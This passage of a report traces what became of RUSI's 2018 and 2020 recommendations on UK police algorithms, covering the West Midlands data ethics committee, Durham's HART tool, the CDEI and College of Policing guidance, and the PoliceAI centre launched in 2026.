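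Babuta and Oswald also wanted to call these tools "classification and prioritisation systems" instead of "predictive policing" or "risk assessment". There is a good case for this, since Northshire's tool sorts people into groups with similar records, and an officer who thinks of the result as a prediction about one person may trust it too much. But the groups are based on how likely their members are to offend in future, so the tool is still making a forecast. Someone in the high-risk group might reasonably feel that the new name hides what the police are doing.

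### The West Midlands ethics committee

West Midlands Police already had a data ethics committee, which the force and the local police and crime commissioner had created to advise on projects from the force's Data Analytics Lab. The lab's data scientists build models and study police data. Oswald chaired the committee from its first formal meeting in April 2019 and was still chair in November 2022. She was therefore already chairing such a committee when she and Babuta recommended that other forces consider them. Jamie Grace, who had written the HART article with her, became vice-chair.

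The West Midlands Police and Crime Commissioner's *West Midlands Police's Ethics Committee Terms of Reference* (2019) provide for data scientists, human rights specialists, local residents and representatives of the force and the commissioner. Members are unpaid and usually meet every quarter. After questioning the lab's staff, they discuss the project without them. They can advise approving the project, approving it with minor or major amendments, or rejecting it, and can ask for more information. The chief constable and commissioner must consider the advice but do not have to follow it, although they would ordinarily give reasons for not doing so.

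The first project was a model to identify known offenders who might move on to more harmful crimes, so that officers could offer them help such as job training, mental health support or addiction treatment. According to the West Midlands Police and Crime Commissioner's *Ethics Committee Minutes* (2019) for 3 April, the lab had not supplied a data protection impact assessment, and committee members received the legal opinion on the day of the meeting. They worried that intelligence reports might implicate people just because they knew offenders, and questioned the use of stop-and-search records where officers had found nothing. The lab had removed ethnicity from the model, and members asked which other variables might stand in for it. They voted unanimously to ask for more information and told the force to get new legal advice.

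The lab returned in July with the force's lead for offender management, Chief Inspector Jane Bailey. The force was managing about 6,000 offenders, but the model produced a list of roughly 48,000, according to the West Midlands Police and Crime Commissioner's *Ethics Committee Minutes* (2019) for that meeting. Bailey said the force could not manage that many and believed many of them would not need it. The result suggests that an algorithm may not save a force work. Members asked for evidence that offender managers were missing very high-risk people, and for a comparison with other ways of achieving the same aim, a request close to the necessity argument in the 2020 paper. They also wanted a protocol for how officers would use the scores and, in time, a randomised trial. The lab said it would examine the effect of excluding searches that had found nothing. The committee again voted unanimously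 to ask for more information.

By November 2022 the force had tried the model in two offender management units. Independent evaluators of the trial raised problems including classification errors and insufficient training, but the West Midlands Police and Crime Commissioner's *RFSDi IOM Evaluation Report* (2023) did not cover the model's technical performance or its overall effect on offender management. The lab now wanted to add people whom the police suspected of offences but lacked the evidence to charge, because offender managers found it useful to step in early. In 2019 ethics committee members had been pleased that the model excluded people who had only been suspects. The West Midlands Police and Crime Commissioner's *Ethics Committee Minutes and Advice 09.11.22* (2023) describe them as "uneasy" about the change, and they again asked for further details.

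The committee noticed when the force wanted to extend the model from offenders to suspects, which would probably have been missed under a one-off approval. It also made the lab justify its choices in public. When someone later made a freedom of information request about AI projects, West Midlands Police could answer part of it by pointing to the committee's published papers.

The committee also prompted changes to a chatbot that answers calls to 101, the police non-emergency number. After members raised concerns, the force began telling callers that they were not talking to a real person, and a redesign let callers bypass the bot and speak to someone, according to the *West Midlands Police Data, Technology and Operational Ethics Panel Annual Report 2024/25*. (The committee had changed its name by then.) In the same year, the committee sent back an algorithm for identifying high-risk stalking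 perpetrators and victims, partly because the algorithm might make too many errors.

But the lab sometimes dropped projects on its own. In July 2020 it told the committee that reports of community tension could not predict violence with any meaningful accuracy, so it would not build the model (West Midlands Police and Crime Commissioner, *Ethics Committee Minutes and Advice*, 2020). Members praised the decision. At the same meeting they asked for more information on two projects to forecast where knife crime and serious violence would occur, including how the lab had checked for bias and whether the forecasts would lead to aggressive policing.

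The committee's powers are weak when the force disagrees. In 2020 a reviewer asked for external legal advice on a model for finding victims of modern slavery, which was part of a data project involving several forces. The project team replied that it knew of no precedent and that "it is not clear what is to be gained" (West Midlands Police and Crime Commissioner, *Ethics Committee Responses and Advice*, 2020). The chief constable can also withhold a project from the committee in very exceptional cases, such as those involving national security, but must tell the commissioner why.

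The ethics committee has also had problems with timing and attendance. In November 2022 members found a cost-benefit study of a drug rehabilitation scheme "fundamentally unsound" because it had no control group, but the work was already finished. The committee's terms provide for a senior police member to explain operations, yet in March 2024 the chair had to ask whether one would attend future meetings, according to the West Midlands Police and Crime Commissioner's *Ethics Committee Minutes and Advice 27.03.2024* (2024).

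Researchers from three universities reviewed the committee's influence in *Ethical review to support responsible artificial intelligence (AI)* (2024), using 26 interviews and other methods. The committee's annual report cites their work as evidence that the committee is a national model. Oswald led the research, so it offers valuable inside knowledge but is not an independent assessment. A region copying the committee would also need people with similar expertise who are willing to work unpaid, and a police force willing to answer their questions for years.

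### Reactions in February 2020

Ian Dyson, the NPCC's lead on information management, responded that police chiefs recognised the need for guidelines. He said they would work with the government, the College of Policing and regulators to "consider their recommendations", but he did not promise to adopt any.

The Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation (CDEI) welcomed the call for clearer national guidelines. ITPro's *"Crucial" oversight needed for police AI use* quoted its chair, Roger Taylor, calling them "crucial" if forces were to have the confidence to innovate legally and ethically. In CDEI's *What next for police technology and ethics?* (2020), staff described forces that were reluctant to use these tools because they were unsure of the law and worried about what local people would think. CDEI was drafting its own ethics framework for police project teams, whose first question was whether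 a technical tool was the best way to solve the problem. It also praised the West Midlands committee for publishing its discussions. One of CDEI's policy advisers had observed the committee's July 2019 meeting.

Cressida Dick, the Metropolitan Police Commissioner, launched the paper with a lecture at RUSI on 24 February. She asked for an "enabling legislative framework", stronger than guidance, that Parliament would debate and the public could comment on. Thompson (2020), in *MPS commissioner calls for legal framework on police use of AI*, quoted her as saying, "Give us the law and we'll work within it."

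Much of the lecture, and the criticism that followed, concerned live facial recognition, which the paper had excluded. Dick said critics of police technology were sometimes "highly inaccurate or highly ill-informed". Hannah Couchman of Liberty called her remarks "misleading and dangerous" (Walawalkar, 2020, *Cressida Dick’s Facial Recognition Remarks ‘Misleading And Dangerous’*). Dick's request pointed to the main gap in RUSI's framework, though neither she nor Couchman was attacking it. National bodies can write guidelines quickly and revise them as technology changes, but only Parliament can give the police new powers, create an offence, or set up a specialist regulator of police algorithms with the power to stop a project.

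National guidelines could not settle disputes over whether the police had legal authority to use a technology, such as the one that had already arisen over facial recognition. In July 2019, researchers at the University of Essex concluded that a court might well find the legal basis for its use inadequate, because no law explicitly authorised it. That October the Information Commissioner's Office, the data protection regulator, recommended a binding statutory code. The Metropolitan Police began using facial recognition operationally in February 2020 without one, and Dick maintained that the existing legal basis was "very strong". A similar dispute could arise over a reoffending tool if a force relied on general police powers to use it.

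## What became of the recommendations, 2020–2026

Babuta and Oswald's proposals first entered government policy through the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation (CDEI), which had commissioned them. CDEI's *Review into bias in algorithmic decision-making*, published in November 2020, included RUSI's findings in its chapter on policing. CDEI advised forces to carry out an integrated impact assessment before investing fully in new software, and referred them to the RUSI paper for what the assessment should contain. It also agreed that a supplier's intellectual property rights must not stop regulators from auditing a model.

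CDEI wanted forces to treat an algorithm's output as police intelligence and attach a confidence rating to it. That would have helped in Durham, where HART gave the same "low risk" label whether the vote among its decision trees was lopsided or very close.

CDEI's review found that many bodies had some responsibility for police data ethics but none had the power or money to take charge. Its one formal recommendation on policing asked the Home Office to define these bodies' roles, make sure they had the necessary expertise and let them set standards. Babuta and Oswald had divided the work among several police organisations, so it made sense to ask the ministry that could fund them to coordinate it. RUSI welcomed the review, naming Babuta as its expert, and called central government support for the police bodies essential.

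CDEI was more reassuring about race than its researchers, Babuta and Oswald, who had found too little evidence to judge how much bias occurred. CDEI wrote that there was "no current evidence of police algorithms in the UK being racially biased", although it called for more research on bias in police data. The same chapter describes the Metropolitan Police's Gangs Matrix, which the data protection regulator had found unlawful. Of the people added to it in 2018, 82.8% were of Black African Caribbean background, compared with 66% of those added in 2019. Those percentages don't prove bias without data on who was involved in gang violence, but they are a good reason to look for it.

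### The 2021 guidance

The Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation's *Ethical Decision-Making Guidance for Police Use of Data Analytics* (2021) is the closest the government came to adopting the 2020 framework. Under the guidance, a senior responsible owner takes each project through five stages: identifying the problem, design, development, testing and deployment. At each stage the owner answers a list of questions, completes certain documents and decides whether to continue.

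Much of CDEI's approach follows the RUSI papers. At the start, the owner must consider whether there is clear evidence that a data tool would improve on a non-technological alternative. This is a milder version of Babuta and Oswald's argument about necessity. CDEI balanced it by also asking whether it might be unethical to leave a more effective tool unused, which Babuta and Oswald had not stressed. The integrated impact assessment comes at the design stage and covers data protection, equality, human rights and the effect on the community. Babuta and Oswald had wanted it to cover accuracy and effectiveness too, but CDEI put most of that material in separate test reports.

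The testing stage includes many of the rules for trials that the 2018 report had recommended. A force first runs the tool on old records, then tries it in live policing, perhaps alongside the existing system, in one area or for a limited time. It sets the criteria for success beforehand, and CDEI insisted that a trial be able to produce a negative result. The 2018 report called for independent evaluators to assess every trial, but CDEI said only that a force "may" need one.

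CDEI included ALGO-CARE as an annex and recommended it to any force developing a machine learning algorithm. The annex keeps the requirement that suppliers provide an expert witness if the force needs one. A police standards website has listed Oswald, Grace and colleagues' *ALGOCARE* (2018) as a live standard since November 2021, but grades it as a set of principles.

CDEI was much less demanding about outside scrutiny. It favoured no particular governance model and expected that most projects would not need a specialist data ethics committee. That is reasonable for software that forecasts how many staff a control room will need. But each force decides which of its projects are risky, so a force that underestimates a project's risk may also not consult the people who would have pointed out the mistake.

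The guidance was similarly weak on publication. CDEI suggested that forces keep an internal list of projects and publish details of particularly high-risk ones, unless this would compromise operations. It mentioned a public register only as one possible form of good practice. An internal list helps a chief constable know what the force is doing, but it does not help other forces find similar tools, a main purpose of the national catalogue proposed in 2020. CDEI said HMICFRS might find the guidance useful but did not give it the job of checking whether forces complied.

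CDEI also had to explain why forces could use these tools when no Act of Parliament specifically covered them. It relied on *Bridges*, a Court of Appeal case about live facial recognition in South Wales. In August 2020 the court found the force's use unlawful, partly because its policies left officers too much discretion over whom to look for and where to put the cameras. But the court did not require a new Act, because sufficiently clear policies, including local ones, could provide the missing rules.

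CDEI said its guidance aimed to fill this gap for data analytics. It could only partly do so, because it mostly lists questions for a force to ask, and the judges in *Bridges* were concerned that the answers were missing. A force with a reoffending model would still need its own published policy on whose records the model may score and how officers may use the scores.

### The end of HART

Durham said it stopped using HART in September 2020, but Fair Trials' *FOI reveals over 12,000 people profiled by flawed Durham police predictive AI* says it was used until 2021. CDEI's bias review, published in November 2020, also described HART as in use. A national catalogue of police algorithms would have settled the end date.

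Fair Trials obtained figures showing that Durham had used HART to assess 12,200 people a total of 22,265 times. It lists 12,262 moderate-risk forecasts, 7,111 low and 3,292 high, which add up to 400 more than the stated total, so at least one number is wrong. By either total, about 15% of the forecasts were high risk, which made those suspects ineligible for Checkpoint.

HART was 53.8% accurate. It chose between three groups, so random guessing would be right about a third of the time, and Fair Trials' comparison to flipping a coin is unfair. The custody officers are a better comparison, and they did almost as well overall. HART had a clearer advantage in its low-risk forecasts, which Thompson reported were right 78.8% of the time, against 66.5% for officers.

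That could be useful to a force deciding who needs little supervision, but Durham apparently did not think it was worth the upkeep. The decision fits awkwardly with what forces had told RUSI, that they were developing such tools mainly to cope with smaller budgets. Proper testing and oversight cost money, and a force that leaves them out of its business case will overestimate the savings. Fair Trials noted that Durham had not released figures on how many people went on to Checkpoint or were prosecuted after an assessment, so it is hard to say how much the false high-risk forecasts harmed the suspects.

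### From advice to professional guidance

In March 2022 the House of Lords Justice and Home Affairs Committee went much further than RUSI, calling for a mandatory register of police algorithms, a national body to certify tools before forces used them, and legislation setting general principles. The government did not accept these proposals. In 2023 police chiefs instead agreed on a Covenant for Using AI in Policing, which commits forces to broad principles such as transparency and accountability.

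The 2018 report recommended that the College of Policing cover algorithms in its Authorised Professional Practice. The College did so on 17 June 2025, almost seven years later, after a public consultation in 2024. It also issued separate guidance on data ethics and on choosing and testing AI tools, according to its *AI guidance and Authorised Professional Practice (APP) on Data Ethics*. Forces are supposed to take Authorised Professional Practice into account, but they can depart from it for a good reason.

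The new guidance draws a good deal on CDEI's work, and through it on RUSI's. The College of Policing's *Data-driven technologies* (2025) contains a diagram adapted from the 2021 guidance. The College's *Introduction* (2025) reuses CDEI's advice on internal working groups, but says that project leads should use one, where CDEI had said it might be helpful. It also tells forces to have a policy with clear limits on how, when and where they will use a tool. This is closer to what the court wanted in *Bridges* than CDEI's list of questions was.

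The largest advance concerns what forces should tell the people affected. In the College of Policing's *Engage* (2025), project leads should tell people when a tool has helped inform a decision about them, give them access to the data used in their case, and let them seek an explanation and challenge the result. Under these rules, a Durham suspect would have learned about the HART forecast and could have corrected a mistake in the record. The College does not say what happens if a force fails to follow them.

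The same page links to a method for judging whether automated analysis intrudes too much on privacy, which Oswald co-wrote for the Alan Turing Institute, the national institute for data science and AI. The page includes a second lesson from *Bridges*, that forces must take reasonable steps to check their tools for discrimination, including by testing them on different demographic groups.

The College of Policing's *Evolve* (2025) keeps the integrated impact assessment and tells forces to retest a supplier's product on their own data. It says officers who review a tool's output should learn about its limitations and how to recognise bias, much as the 2018 report had suggested. It also says forces should publish a standard transparency record on the government's website for each algorithm that meets the official criteria. One such record, *Hampshire and Thames Valley Police DARAT*, describes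 a tool for grading the risk of future domestic abuse. The two forces' stated reason for the tool is that the existing DASH questionnaire was not designed to make predictions and has no well-defined outcome to predict.

The College of Policing is less clear about registers. The introduction to its guidance describes an internal list, with publication for particularly high-risk projects where appropriate, and a force that wants to publish little can follow that. But *Embed* says senior leaders should keep a record of all data-driven technology and make it available to the public.

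Campaigners had criticised the draft. Privacy International said that the police should already have been following the laws it described but did not appear to be, and doubted that the guidance would necessarily lead officers to lawful decisions. StopWatch, which campaigns on stop and search, objected that the draft called police data only "potentially" unrepresentative and offered no remedy, and argued that transparency reports and evaluations were not enough.

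StopWatch's criticism of the wording had some merit, and the wording remains in the final version. In its 2020 review, CDEI warned of a "significant risk" of bias from police data and said that the data could reflect unlawful policing. The College uses a very similar passage but drops the word "significant" and the mention of unlawful policing. Its example of unrepresentative data is that many crimes go unreported, which is a real problem but a different one from officers searching some groups more than others. In the final guidance, the College does suggest testing a model's performance with anonymous demographic data, and it links to CDEI's advice on reducing bias.

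### What forces and researchers found

Two months after the College published its guidance, Sayer, Polajnar and Spence (2025), in *RUDI*, reported that forces were exploring algorithms on their own because national guidance was lacking. Between June and September 2023, the researchers interviewed staff at a large English force that had built a pilot model to rank suspects. From April to July 2024, they helped a smaller force prepare a business case for a model to rank high-harm suspects, working with its domestic abuse unit. They used this experience to write their own guide for forces, which covers each stage from deciding why a model is needed to using it.

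The claim about guidance was literally wrong, since CDEI's had existed since 2021. Sayer and colleagues also complained, more narrowly, that no national guidance explained the practical work of building a model, such as what expertise a force needs or whether simpler analysis would do. Their fieldwork also ended before the College acted. Still, they worked closely with two forces for months and described a gap that CDEI had tried to fill three years earlier, so CDEI's guidance probably had little effect on those forces. Two forces are a small sample, but better evidence is hard to find because CDEI did not ask forces to report whether they used the guidance.

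The research on racial bias that Babuta and Oswald requested has also been slow to appear. When Sayer and colleagues discussed racial bias in 2025, they relied heavily on American studies, including work on PredPol and on a risk assessment tool used in American courts. For Britain, they mainly cited the Gangs Matrix, which the Metropolitan Police decommissioned in February 2024, and the argument that HART's predictors could discriminate indirectly. They also noted that few independent evaluations existed and that police often did not publish their own tests. Without those results, researchers cannot easily do the study RUSI wanted.

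In February 2025 Amnesty International called for a ban on predictive policing, arguing that both mapping and individual risk assessment repeat the racial bias in police records. The NPCC replied that forces have limited resources and the public would expect them to concentrate on areas with the most reported crime. This is a fairly good defence of hotspot patrols, but it has little bearing on scoring individuals. It also relies on reported crime, and Amnesty's objection was partly about how the police come to record crime.

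The Metropolitan Police's data protection assessment for a trial of software from the American company Palantir gave outsiders a document to scrutinise. Computer Weekly's *Met Palantir pilot* (2026) examined it and found gaps concerning surveillance, transparency and consultation with staff.

### PoliceAI and the public register

The UK government finally moved towards a central body in January 2026, when its White Paper announced a National Police Service that would eventually take over all national policing responsibilities. The first step for algorithms was PoliceAI, a national centre that opened on 10 June with £75 million over three years, according to *Launch of PoliceAI* (2026). The College of Policing hosts it until the new service exists.

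The UK government's *Police use of artificial intelligence (AI)* (2026) gives PoliceAI several tasks that RUSI had called for. PoliceAI's laboratory will test commercial and open-source models, measure their accuracy and let forces try them on data before live use. PoliceAI will also maintain a public register of the AI tools that forces use, listing each tool's purpose, its risks and what the force has done about them. The government expects every chief constable to contribute and says it will act if they do not. The register goes further than the "high-level" catalogue of 2020, although police leaders were still working out what forces could withhold.

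PoliceAI is not the independent evaluator that the 2018 report proposed. The government has told it to help forces adopt AI "rapidly but responsibly", and it will sometimes have adapted the tools it tests. Because it has to show quick results, it may find it awkward to report that a popular product doesn't work. It also won't judge whether it is ethical for a force to use a tool. Chief officers will still decide whether to use it, as they did in 2017.

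Police forces may soon face less local scrutiny of their decisions about algorithms, because the government plans to abolish police and crime commissioners. The West Midlands ethics committee advises both the commissioner and the chief constable. Other forces that want a similar committee will need to find someone other than a commissioner to share responsibility for it.

In its first year PoliceAI will focus on case files, disclosure of evidence, crime records and the analysis of images and video. These are sensible places to start, because officers can often check the result against the original document or recording, which they can't do with a forecast of what someone will do over the next two years. The register may therefore matter more than the laboratory for the tools RUSI studied.

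Oswald now leads PROBabLE Futures, a research project at Northumbria University on police use of AI. Police Professional's *Safeguards can't keep up with AI in policing* (2026) reported that a public register was one of the team's central demands, and that a first version was due in the autumn. The team also studies "chaining", in which one AI system passes its output to another. A register that lists tools one by one could miss errors that build up along a chain. The team warned that police AI was already more complicated and changing faster than most people in the system realised.

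Problems with data could also limit what PoliceAI achieves. RUSI's *Police.AI* warned that police AI will only be as good as its data, and that combining records from different forces remains a daunting task. Officers had told Babuta much the same in 2017.

Parliament has not passed an Act specifically for police algorithms. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 loosened the general limits on fully automated decisions, but it makes little difference to a tool like HART because an officer makes the final decision. In December 2025 the government began consulting on a new legal framework for biometrics, facial recognition and "similar technologies", which partly meets Cressida Dick's 2020 request. That phrase may not cover a program that scores people using their police records.

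Liberty's *Demand Limits on Police AI* asks for binding rules on data, mandatory independent testing before use, a traceable record of how each system reached its results, and a regulator to enforce them. In 2018 Babuta, Oswald and Rinik also recommended independent evaluation and the ability to reconstruct a prediction, but they relied on guidance, contracts and inspection to achieve this.

| Recommendation | Outcome by 2026 | Source |
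|---|---|---|
| National guidance (2018, 2020) | Issued in 2021 and made part of official police guidance in 2025; forces can depart from it | Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation; College of Policing |
| Rules and independent evaluation for trials (2018) | Guidance covers trials, but independent evaluation is not compulsory; PoliceAI now tests some tools | Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation; UK government |
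| Telling people about predictions (2018) | Included in the 2025 guidance | College of Policing |
| Integrated impact assessment (2020) | Adopted in the 2021 and 2025 guidance | Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation; College of Policing |
| Clear national roles (2020) | CDEI asked the Home Office to define them; PoliceAI took on some in 2026 | Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation; UK government |
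| Inspection by HMICFRS (2018, 2020) | The 2021 guidance gives it no inspection role | Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation |
| National catalogue of algorithms (2020) | Public register promised, with a first version due in autumn 2026 | UK government; Police Professional |
| Regional data ethics committees (2020) | Optional in 2021; the 2025 guidance tells forces to seek advice from local boards | Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation; College of Policing |
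| Research on racial bias in the UK (2020) | CDEI repeated the call; researchers in 2025 still relied heavily on American studies | Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation; Sayer and colleagues |
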